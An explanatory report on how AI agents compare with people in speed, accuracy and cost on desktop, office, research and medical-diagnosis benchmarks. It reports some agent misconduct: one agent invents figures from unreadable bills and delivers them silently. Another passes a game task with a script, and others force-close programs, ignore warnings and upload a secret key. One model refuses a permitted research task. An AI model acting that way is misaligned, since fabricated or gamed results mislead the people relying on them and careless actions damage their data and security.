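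The people thus took 173 times as many actions as the agents before the merging, and 29 times as many after it. Even after the merging, the actions are not equivalent. Wang and colleagues note that a person might type a short phrase in one action, while an agent might type an entire file. The agents also did most of their work by writing programs, and one command can change thousands of spreadsheet rows that a person might edit by hand.

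Counts can also mislead when comparing agents. If an agent clicks on a field, types some text and presses Enter in a single request, Aggarwal and colleagues count one batch and three actions. When they allowed Astra at its highest effort only one action per screenshot, it made more than twice as many requests and its average time rose from 127 seconds to 183 with the same score, even though its average number of actions fell from 19.9 to 16.5.

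### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, combine success and steps in a Weighted Efficiency Score (WES). The first part of the score gives each successful task credit according to how directly the agent completed it:

WES⁺ = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *n* tasks of *r* × *h*/*a*

For each task, *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *h* is the number of steps in the human reference, and *a* is the number of steps the agent took. The second part penalizes agents that spend a long time on tasks they fail:

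WES = WES⁺ × (1 − *f*/*S*)

Here *f* is the average number of steps on failed tasks, and *S* is the maximum number of steps allowed.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks that each need six steps, with a limit of 50 steps per task. It completes one in 12 steps and another in 24, and fails the other two after an average of 40. WES⁺ is (0.5 + 0.25)/4 = 0.19. The penalty multiplies this by 0.2, so WES is 0.04. If the limit were 100 and the agent behaved the same way, the penalty would multiply WES⁺ by 0.6 and WES would be 0.11. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own limit, but this means that a higher limit can raise an agent's score.

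The penalty also doesn't depend on how many tasks the agent fails. If an agent completes 99 tasks by the shortest route and fails the only other task after reaching the step limit, *f* equals *S* and its WES is zero.

For the human reference, two computer science students worked out the fewest steps needed for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, rather than recording what people did. They often started from answers in online forums, and they checked each other's work and carried out the steps to confirm that they worked. Ordinary people click on the wrong menu and undo mistakes, so they would also score below 1. A low WES shows that an agent took a long route or failed often, but doesn't by itself show that the agent is less efficient than a person.

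The students prepared two versions of each path, one that counts every action and one that groups actions a user could perform without looking at the screen again. The best agent in the study, Agent S2, a 2025 system running on Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4%. Its WES was 15.6% measured against the first version and 9.6% against the second.

Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But these figures are the success rate divided by each WES, so they include the penalty for failures as well as any extra steps. In the four-task example, the same division gives about 13, although the successful attempts took only two and four times as many steps as necessary.

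### Adding the time to check

None of these measures includes the time it takes to find out whether the agent succeeded. Consider again the person who succeeds 90% of the time in 60 minutes and the agent that succeeds 60% of the time in 6 minutes. As in the earlier calculation about delegating, someone checks every agent result perfectly in *c* minutes and the person redoes the failures. With the agent's own six minutes added, the average time per task is:

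6 + *c* + 0.4 × 60 = 30 + *c* minutes

The agent therefore saves time only if checking takes less than 30 minutes, or 36 if the person can do other work while the agent runs.

The joint success rate depends on whether the person and the agent fail on the same tasks. If the agent fails every task the person fails, the joint rate is 90%, no better than the person alone. If their failures are unrelated, the person completes 90% of the tasks the agent fails, and the joint rate is 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 96%. It could exceed 96% only if the person completed more than 90% of the tasks the agent fails, which is unlikely if hard tasks tend to be hard for both.

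The calculation assumes that the person starts over and learns nothing from the failed attempt. It also assumes that the tasks the agent fails take the person the usual 60 minutes. If those tasks are harder and take 90 minutes each, the average becomes 42 + *c*, and checking must take less than 18 minutes. Finally, the calculation assumes that checking takes the same time for good and bad work, although people may spot a bad result quickly and need longer to be sure of a good one.

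OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to professional work. Experts compared models' work with human professionals' work without being told which was which. If a professional tries the model once on a task, then does it by hand if the result isn't good enough, the expected time is the model's time, plus the time to review its work, plus (1 − win rate) multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's version, so the formula may count some usable work as needing to be redone.

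*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares the average time the professionals needed to do a task, 404 minutes, with the average time they needed to review a model's version, 109 minutes. If GPT-5's work had always been good enough, using it would have been at most 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. Once failed work was redone, it was 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement had described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the time spent reviewing and redoing work.

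Checking is also rarely perfect. Human experts in GDPval agreed with each other's comparisons only 71% of the time. Suppose that a quick check in the earlier example takes five minutes and catches three quarters of the agent's failures, and that a perfect check takes 20. If the person still succeeds on 90% of the tasks they redo, the options are:

| Arrangement | Average time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
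| Agent alone | 6 minutes | 60% |
| Agent with a quick check | 29 minutes | 87% |
| Agent with a perfect check | 50 minutes | 96% |
| Person alone | 60 minutes | 90% |

The first three are on the Pareto frontier, but the person working alone is not, because the agent with a perfect check is both faster and more accurate.

To decide between the quick check and the person alone, Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of results with undetected errors, which gives a break-even time. Here the quick check saves 31 minutes per task and lets through three more failures per hundred tasks, so the break-even time is 31/0.03 minutes, or about 17 hours. The quick check is worthwhile if an undetected failure takes less time than that to deal with later. If the person and the agent tend to fail on the same tasks, more of the redone work will fail and the break-even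 time will be lower.

People who trust an agent too much will check too little, so they work faster but less accurately. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that compared drafts containing nine figures with companies' financial filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was given the true error rate. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a study that measured only the reviewer's time would have counted the skipped checks as a gain in speed.

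In Lijo's model, it makes sense to stop checking an agent's work once its error rate falls below a threshold. The threshold is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost by missing an error and the time needed to repair it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent had reached it, an evaluator would have to audit 352 results of the same kind and find no errors.

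## What have the comparisons found for operating a computer?

In 2024, agents were far behind people on desktop tasks that take a newcomer about two minutes, but by 2026 they were ahead. The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for speed, because evaluators still compare new agents with a group of students who took the test in 2024. On work that takes people hours, agents now finish quickly but often leave something undone, and the human times are only approximate.

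### The students who attempted OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for a Linux desktop with a web browser, an office suite, an email program, an image editor, a media player and a code editor. Most tasks, such as making the text on a slide bold and adding notes, need only one program, but 101 need several. A script checks the resulting files and settings. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because they require a feature that the program doesn't have, and the correct response is to say so.

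The baseliners were computer science majors with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used these programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%), and their median time was 111.94 seconds. Their success rates were similar across the five categories of software, between 70.5% and 75.0%.

The students failed more often on longer tasks. They succeeded on 84.9% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81.1% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.6% of those that took longer. The slowest third of the tasks accounted for more than half of the failures. Some of this pattern is probably circular, since a student who got lost in the menus and then failed could have taken long enough to put a short task in the slowest group.

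The best agent, which used GPT-4 and worked from a text outline of the screen, completed 12.24% of the tasks. Agents that had only screenshots, which are closer to what the students saw, completed at most 5.8%. Xie and colleagues stopped the agents after 15 steps, which may have kept them from completing a few tasks but can hardly explain a gap of 60 points.

A more important problem was inaccurate mouse clicks, which were involved in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failed attempts. The agent often planned the right steps but missed the button. The agents' results also varied much more by task category than the students' did. GPT-4 completed 26.5% of the tasks in the image and code editors but only 3.0% of those that needed several programs. Tasks were easier for agents when they could type a command instead of clicking, such as to force a program to close.

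The same study included a small retest of WebArena, in which students working under the same conditions completed 88% of 100 tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. The five students in WebArena's own study had completed 78.24%. Both studies recruited computer science students, but they used different samples of tasks, which may explain some of the roughly ten-point difference. The WebArena agent that scored 80.4% in May 2026 did slightly better than the original group but much worse than the retest group. OSWorld's human score might change by a similar amount if someone tested a new group.

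### Less accurate and much slower in 2025

A year later, agents were more accurate but very slow. OSWorld-Human compared 16 agents, and the best completed 41.4% of the OSWorld tasks, still about 30 points below the students. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs in a document. They estimate that a person with introductory computer experience would need less than 30 seconds, which would make the agent at least 24 times slower. This comparison covers only one task, and nobody timed a person doing it.

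Leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary by the study's measure, which includes a penalty for failed tasks. Those extra steps alone would not make a task take 24 times as long, so each step must also have been slow. To find out why, Abhyankar and colleagues timed the parts of two agents' loops on 39 OSWorld tasks.

Agent S2, which ran on GPT-4.1 for this test, first retrieves notes on similar tasks. At each step, it takes a screenshot and has the large model plan the next move. A smaller vision model then finds the coordinates of the target, the harness performs the action, and the large model assesses whether it worked. The other agent, GTA1, ran on OpenAI's o3. It generates several plans at once, then calls the model again to judge which is best.

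| Part of the loop | Agent S2, share of time | GTA1, share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Judging the plans | not used | 22.5% |
| Reflecting on the last action | 33.6% | not used |
| Retrieving notes | 3.1% | not used |
| Finding the target on the screen | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Taking screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Clicking and typing | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Clicking, typing and taking screenshots together took about 3% of S2's time and 1% of GTA1's, so speeding them up would have saved very little time.

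The calls to the large model also became slower as a task went on, because the prompt at every step contained the history of all the previous steps. A late step could take three times as long as an early one. A person remembers roughly what they have done and doesn't reread a full record before each click. The slowdown made agents' mistakes especially time-consuming, because a missed click added steps at the end of the task, when steps were slowest. When GTA1 failed to locate its target, it sometimes needed as many as 30 extra steps on one task.

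In one task, the agents had to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long. Both succeeded, so their success rates don't reflect how long they took.

### When someone else does the clicking

Another study, *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), suggests that models were already good at deciding what to press on simple interfaces. It compared models with people in a cognitive walkthrough, which tests whether newcomers can find their way around an interface by having participants say aloud what they would press and why.

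Ten people who had never used the apps took part. Five tried a language-learning app and five tried a travel-booking app, with six tasks for each app. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times. A researcher shared the app's screen and clicked for the people. For the models, a second AI acted as facilitator and displayed the next screen from a set of stored images. Neither the people nor the models could therefore fail by missing a button when clicking, which had been the most common error in OSWorld.

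| | Tasks completed | Average steps on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 7.5 |

Both differences in completion were statistically significant, but the comparison favored the models in several ways. People and models had the same task instructions, which asked them to think aloud and point out anything confusing. The models also had directions to list the plausible next steps, rate how likely each was to work and then choose. Zhong and colleagues had refined these directions on the language app, using a task nearly the same as one in the test. The models could also consult a complete history of the screens they had visited, while some people went to the wrong place because they misremembered where they had seen a setting.

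The extra steps partly reflect a different aim. One participant looking for a podcast tried two other tabs before the correct one, and explained that as a new user she wanted to see what each contained. Exploring like this is reasonable in a walkthrough, but the researchers counted every detour as inefficiency. They didn't compare completion times, so the result is weak evidence about speed.

The models' success made them less useful for testing an interface. The people revealed ten places where a user might go wrong, while the models' 16 runs together revealed only three.

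### Agents pass the students

Agents passed OSWorld's human score in 2026. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that by July, the best exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified, the OSWorld team's updated release of the benchmark. The paper compares this with the students' 72.36% from 2024, as other evaluators still do. The students attempted the original version, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test. The students were also new to the programs, and someone who uses a spreadsheet every day would probably do better.

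Gains in speed came later. In the September 2026 tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% with partial credit and took 89.5 seconds on average. Its full-completion rate of 87.2% is the fairer comparison with the students' 72.36%.

The students' 111.94 seconds and Astra's 89.5 don't show that the agent is 25% faster, because the two times cover different sets of tasks. The students' time covers all 369 tasks, while Astra's covers 50 that Aggarwal and colleagues chose from 295 to reproduce agents' scores on the larger set. They didn't choose the 50 to match human times. When they tested the method on agents they had left out of the selection, an agent's average time on the 50 tasks differed from its average on all 295 by about 31 seconds, which is more than the 22 seconds between Astra and the students.

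The human figure is also a median, whereas Astra's is a mean. A few very long tasks can raise a mean sharply while barely changing the median, and some OSWorld tasks took the students 15 minutes or more. The students' mean was therefore probably well above 112 seconds, so this mismatch probably makes Astra's lead look smaller than it was. Aggarwal and colleagues plot agents' median times against the human figures, but those human figures still cover all 369 tasks. A proper comparison would use the students' results on the same 50 tasks.

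The evidence supports the conclusion that the agent was more accurate than the students and no longer much slower. Not every agent matched the students' speed. Of the 56 combinations of model, harness and settings in the study, 34 had a partial-credit score above 72.36%. Only six of those also had a mean time below the students' median: four with GPT-6 Astra, one with Claude Opus 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. More would presumably meet both conditions if the agents' times were also medians.

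Astra was faster than the 2025 agents partly because it needed fewer calls to the model. It often sent several actions at once, so an average task took 19 actions in about six batches. Each batch took about 15 seconds, including the model's reasoning time. By comparison, Agent S2 averaged at least 48 seconds a step on the user-account task.

Astra's speed can depend heavily on the method it uses. It succeeded in all five attempts at cleaning up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet. In one attempt, it entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds. In another, it selected the whole column, entered the formula once and took 40 seconds. A person who knew that shortcut would also save time, so a comparison with newcomers partly measures knowledge of the software.

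### Tasks that take people hours

With the original tasks close to solved, the OSWorld team published 108 much longer ones in June, in *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In one, the user wants to be reimbursed for the costs of a conference they attended. The agent must read the reimbursement policy, find the receipts in an email inbox and check them against bank records. It must also look up the user's employee number in an old claim, then fill in the form and attach the evidence.

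The median human time is about 1.6 hours, but this is much less precise than the students' times. Two annotators each chose a time range for every task, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. Yuan and colleagues took the midpoint of each range and, if the annotators disagreed, the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10–30 minutes and the other 2–5 hours, the task's time would be 65 minutes, which lies outside both ranges. The result is also meant to represent a skilled user, whereas the 2024 times came from newcomers.

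Two people also worked through each task to check that the instructions and scoring made sense, and the team revised or removed tasks that were infeasible or ambiguous. This is good evidence that the tasks are solvable. But the main results don't include a human success rate, and skilled people might not score 100%. Fully completing a task requires meeting all of its scored checkpoints, and tasks have 27 on average. Someone with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would fully complete only about 58% of such tasks.

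The best agent in June, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Full completion and partial score can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). On the reimbursement task, one agent earned 76% of the credit but still failed. It took 493 steps and submitted a claim with five expense lines, but it made mistakes in the daily allowances and left out some images of the evidence, so an accounts department might well send the claim back.

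Agents often lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked the user. They also struggled with some tasks that people do quickly. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page, which a person can easily close. The agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks. Being slow makes the agent less accurate in this task, so a separate measure of speed would miss part of the effect of being slow.

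### Getting the result without using the interface

Agents sometimes complete a task in a way that people rarely would. One task includes the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser, in which the player must jump over obstacles in time. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by adding a script to the page to read the pixels and press the keys. Yuan and colleagues did not count this run as evidence that the agent could react to a moving screen.

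GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, direct file changes or other programmatic methods on 77 of the 108 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.7. These methods are often an advantage, since a user who wants a corrected spreadsheet may not care whether the agent opened the spreadsheet program. But they can also lead an agent to disregard part of the request. In the original OSWorld, an agent told to cut a video with a particular program used a different one because it could run that one with a typed command.

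Agents also took risks in some runs, forcing programs to close and ignoring warnings about recovering documents. Another agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site, including a file that contained a secret key. Side effects like these don't necessarily lower the task score, so an agent and a careful person could receive the same score for work that an employer would value very differently.

### Fifteen minutes against an hour and a half

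By September, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort had a partial score of 75.0% on 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks and took an average of 914 seconds (about 15 minutes). At its highest effort, it scored 76.9% in about 21 minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues selected the 52 tasks from a pool of 63, so the rise from June's 54.8% reflects both a newer model and a different set of tasks.

Astra's time is about a sixth of the human median of 96 minutes, but the human figure is for finishing a task, and Astra's partial score of 75.0% doesn't show how many tasks it finished. Astra could have completed three quarters of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest, or earned three quarters of the credit on every task and completed none. The June results suggest something in between, since the agents then had partial scores far above their rates of full completion.

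An employer would also need to know how long it takes to find and fix the agent's errors and omissions. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to check the reimbursement claim and another 20 to correct the allowances and add the images. With the agent's 15 minutes, the job takes 55 minutes instead of 96. If the person can't tell which parts are wrong and has to go back through every receipt, most of that saving disappears.

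## What have the comparisons found for professional and research work?

In 2025, agents finished professional tasks more than eight times as fast as people, but they did much of the work badly. Comparisons from October and November 2026 are more favorable to agents. The best model needed less computing time than research experts to get the same results from machine learning experiments, and a diagnostic system was far more accurate than generalist doctors on simulated cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was about as good as people with AI help at building AI agents for businesses.

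### Fast but inaccurate in 2025

Wang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared people and agents on office work. They used a US government database of occupations to identify five widely used skills: data analysis, engineering, computation (including routine administrative work), writing and design. They chose 16 tasks that need these skills, such as checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's landing page. Fourteen came from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, and the researchers wrote the other two.

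Each task went to three people hired on Upwork who had relevant education and did similar work for a living. These 48 workers could use any software they liked, including AI tools, while a program recorded their screens, clicks and typing. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source harness OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. A scoring program checked each result at several points, so the success rates include credit for partly finished work.

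| Skill | Tasks | People | Average of the four agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% (Manus) |
| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Computation | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% (Manus) |
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% (OpenHands with Claude) |
| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% (ChatGPT Agent) |
| All tasks | 16 | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0% (Manus) |

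Wang and colleagues say the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. These figures must be percentage points, because the overall scores differ by 31.6 points for Manus and 50.1 for OpenHands with GPT-4o. In relative terms, the agents scored 37% to 59% lower.

No agent was best at everything. Manus led in data analysis but scored zero in engineering, where the agents had to install and run software as well as write code. OpenHands with Claude came close to people in writing, but the only two writing tasks were a quarterly report and a job description, which both have a fairly fixed structure. ChatGPT Agent had trouble reaching the test websites, probably because of login and security restrictions, so its score partly reflects a lack of access.

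The scores also leave out some of what people did better. Two of the three people who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all four agents designed only for laptops. If the scorer didn't check for this, the extra work made those people slower without raising their scores.

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, found a similar gap on more everyday requests. They built LiveAgentBench's 374 tasks from questions that people had posted on forums, social media and video sites. People scored 69.25%, or 259 of the 374 tasks. The paper's figure of 23.85% for agents is the average of five commercial products:

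| Product | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Manus | 35.29% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 27.54% |
| Perplexity Research | 23.80% |
| Coze Space | 18.45% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 14.17% |

Missing features lowered this average. Gemini Deep Research didn't accept images, audio or video, so it scored zero on tasks that included them. On tasks with text files, which it could open, it scored 24.3%, compared with 73.33% for people. Unreliable tools also lowered scores. AWorld, an open-source agent framework that isn't in the average, failed 11.76% of the tasks because it was unstable.

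The human score is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues don't report who the people were, how many took part or how long they took. Two people independently answered each question to check it, and a third stepped in if they disagreed, but the paper doesn't say whether the human score came from those answers. It says people completed their 69% of the tasks "without effort", which is hard to judge without times and seems at odds with their failing three in ten. Most of the tasks are in Chinese, so familiarity with Chinese websites probably helped.

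The 34-point gap between people and the best product is too large for these uncertainties to account for. But it is out of date, because the agents in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the best success rate on OSWorld's desktop tasks roughly doubled over the following year.

### Invented figures

Some of the agents' failures were hard to notice. In one task that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to copy data from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which is easy for a person. The agent couldn't extract the numbers, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a spreadsheet that looked finished. Its written reasoning didn't mention that the numbers were made up.

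In another task, the user supplied companies' annual reports as PDFs. The agent had difficulty reading the numbers, so it searched the web for other copies and used those. Because the reports were public, this might only have added time. With a company's private files, the agent could easily have ended up with the wrong data.

The researchers suspect that training encourages such behavior if it rewards a model for producing an output without checking how the model produced it. The agent that had invented the bill data looked at the bills one by one and filled in the spreadsheet correctly when the researchers gave it an outline of how a person had done the task. The agent was therefore more capable than its first attempt suggested, but an employer would still have received invented figures from that attempt.

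Agents also made calculation errors in 37.5% of their data analysis attempts, often because they had misread the instructions. One agent grouped entries by date without being asked to.

Invented data affects measurements of speed as well as accuracy. An agent that makes up the figures for five bills will finish sooner than one that reads the bills. The person checking the spreadsheet then has to go back to the original bills, because nothing in the spreadsheet looks wrong.

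### How much time and money did the agents save?

Across all 16 tasks, the agents took 88.6% less time than people. To keep quick failures from skewing the result, Wang and colleagues also compared times on only the tasks that both agents and people completed successfully. On those, the agents took 88.3% less time, or about seven minutes for each hour a person took.

Comparing speed only on tasks that both the person and the agent completed successfully creates a different problem, because the remaining tasks tend to be ones that suit agents. An agent can clean up a large spreadsheet with a short program, so that task stays in the comparison. A task that involves scanned bills drops out if the agent can't read them, even though it might have taken the agent a long time to do properly.

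Suppose four tasks each take a person 50 minutes. An agent completes three of them in 5 minutes each and fails the fourth, which it would have needed 40 minutes to do correctly. On the three tasks that both complete, the agent saves 90% of the time. If it had done all four correctly, it would have saved 72.5%. The two published figures are almost identical, but this doesn't rule out such a bias, because the 88.6% includes the time agents spent on failed attempts, not the time they would have needed to succeed.

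The same caution applies to METR's remark that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete. METR says many agents take fewer steps than engineers and write code much faster. Fast coding probably also helped agents in the 2025 study, where they wrote programs even for visual design.

METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Its follow-up research found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. An agent that quickly passes the tests may therefore still leave work for a person to finish.

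The human times in the 2025 study also reflect some AI use, because 24.5% of the people's workflows involved AI tools. Three quarters of those who used AI had it help with particular steps, and they worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. The rest had it do the whole task and were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and fix what the AI produced.

These differences are weak evidence about the effect of AI, since the workers chose how to use it and the less skilled ones may have been more likely to give AI the whole task. If 24.5% means about 12 of the 48 recordings, the slower group had only about three people. The effect on the comparison with agents is small, because AI use would have shortened the average human time by only 3% or 4%, taking the two percentages at face value.

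The difference in price was even larger than the difference in time. People charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less).

Those prices include failed attempts but not the work of finding and fixing them. If a person had to redo half of the Claude agent's tasks at the usual price, the total would be $14.79 per task, a saving of 40%, not counting the price of paying someone to check the results. Review and rework also take time, and in GDPval they removed most of GPT-5's apparent speed-up.

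Dividing the work differently might save more. Manus failed one data analysis task because it got stuck looking for the files. When a person found the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is only one task, but it shows that an agent can fail a job because of one small step that a person could do.

### People and agents with the same AI helper

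Two studies from autumn 2026 controlled the AI help that people received. In both, the helper was Claude Opus 4.8.

*AppSci-Bench* tests the work of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for a business. A language model plays the customer, describing the job loosely and giving details only when asked. The builder questions the customer, explores a copy of the company's systems, then writes and submits the agent. The researchers test the agent on new cases.

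Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and no participant had written any of them. They could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and had a soft limit of four hours. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone for up to three hours in a harness called AppSci-Agent. Both sides could question the customer, and the same tests scored their submissions.

| What the submitted agent had to do | The two people's scores | Opus 4.8 alone, average of three attempts |
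|---|---|---|
| Review supplier invoices | 99% and 99% | 72% |
| Summarize customer calls | 45% and 74% | 64% |
| Find policy violations in documents | 43% and 66% | 35% |
| Make slides | 43% and 64% | 70% |
| Handle airline customers | 56% and 68% | 61% |
| Answer questions about customer records | 51% and 70% | 65% |
| Handle bank customers | 9% and 21% | 9% |

Averaged over the seven tasks, people scored 58% and the agent 54%. That 4-point difference means little because two people on the same task often scored 20 points apart. The better of the two people beat the agent on six tasks, but taking the better of two attempts favors the people.

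People were clearly better at finding out what the customer wanted. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model on this measure. People kept returning to the customer as they worked, and half of them exchanged more than 20 messages. The agent usually asked its questions first and then built. But asking more didn't guarantee a better product. Both people who worked on the slides task uncovered 88% of the requirements but scored below the agent.

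The harness may account for some of the people's small lead. They had Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and the model working alone also did better there than in AppSci-Agent. With instructions to test and improve its own work, it scored 43.2% in Claude Code and 34.9% in AppSci-Agent on the benchmark's main measure. For each test case, this measure takes the lowest score among three separately built agents, so it can't be higher than their average score.

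Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 59.1% on the strict measure, slightly above the people's ordinary average of 58%. On the bank task, it scored 24.3%, higher than either person. The newer model alone therefore probably outperformed people helped by the older model, although there was no limit on how much text it could generate. Each task had only two people, so a different group could easily change that result.

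The researchers don't report how long people took, but the agent was probably much faster. Opus 4.8's median build in AppSci-Agent took 13.4 minutes, while the people were exchanging dozens of messages with a customer.

TasteVal, from October 2026, covers only designing and interpreting machine learning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight test tasks secret, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher chooses which web pages in nine languages to train a small language model on. A first experiment might give every language an equal share of the training text. The researcher then studies the results and decides what to change.

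The AI coder runs each experiment on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last up to 120 hours.

The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. Each of the 20 models had six attempts per task, and the baseline for each task is the best expert's attempt.

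Jaffe and Sherburn measure speed in chip time, using what they call a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needs to reach a score / chip time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two attempts end with different scores, the researchers compare the times at the lower score. They count the better attempt's time until it first reached that score, and the other attempt's whole time budget.

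The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the experts even at the bottom of that range. The researchers compared the best human attempt with the model's average, which favors the experts, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert was probably larger.

The figure of 2.3 comes only partly from comparing the model with people. The direct comparison ignores any progress a model makes after passing an expert's final score, so for the newest models Jaffe and Sherburn measured the multiplier against Opus 5.0 and then converted it to the human scale. The figure also doesn't show whether a model would finish before a person, because models could think for as long as they liked between experiments, within the 120-hour limit.

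An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, so the model could make about 30 attempts for the same money. Both figures include the chip and the coding agent. The expert figure also includes pay at $119 an hour, which means the experts averaged fewer than 80 paid hours per attempt.

Models' efficiency has improved much faster than their final results. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert baseline, regardless of the chip time used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models have therefore recently improved mostly at reaching a good result with fewer or shorter experiments.

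The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither side was very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions and all of the experts', and it found no major component in any of them that was new to the literature. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods.

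Every task has a clear score that is quick to compute, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts hadn't attempted these harder versions, so their performance might have fallen just as much, and with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The small number of tasks is also the main reason Opus 5.5's result has a wide interval. That result covers only seven tasks because the model refused to do the eighth.

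### Doctors with and without reference books

Microsoft's comparison of AI with doctors shows how much the conditions people work under can matter. Its system, MAI-DxO, asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, it imitates a panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis. The comparison used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into interactive exercises.

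Microsoft first announced results in mid-2025. *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times* (Mikhail, 2025) reported that Microsoft's AI tool diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for the human baseline of 21 American and British doctors. But the doctors were all generalists, and Microsoft barred them from using search engines, textbooks or AI and from consulting colleagues or specialists, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

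Doctors facing a rare disease would normally look things up, so the result didn't show how they would do under ordinary working conditions. One could defend the ban as a way of testing what doctors know, but a model's training already includes a great deal of medical text.

The version published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 gave doctors references in one comparison and added more typical cases from emergency departments. The 2026 figures for doctors come from a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

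| Cases | What the doctors could consult | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, 2025 | Nothing | 19.9% | 85% |
| Difficult journal cases, 2026 | Nothing | 22% | 83% |
| Difficult journal cases, 2026 | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department cases, 2026 | Not stated in the report | 47% | 80% |

Doctors with references scored 14 points higher than those without, which closes about a quarter of the gap on the difficult cases. The system's reported advantage also depends on which doctors are the baseline. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which matches the comparison with doctors who had references. The Korean report led with a figure of up to 3.7 times, based on the comparison with doctors who had no references.

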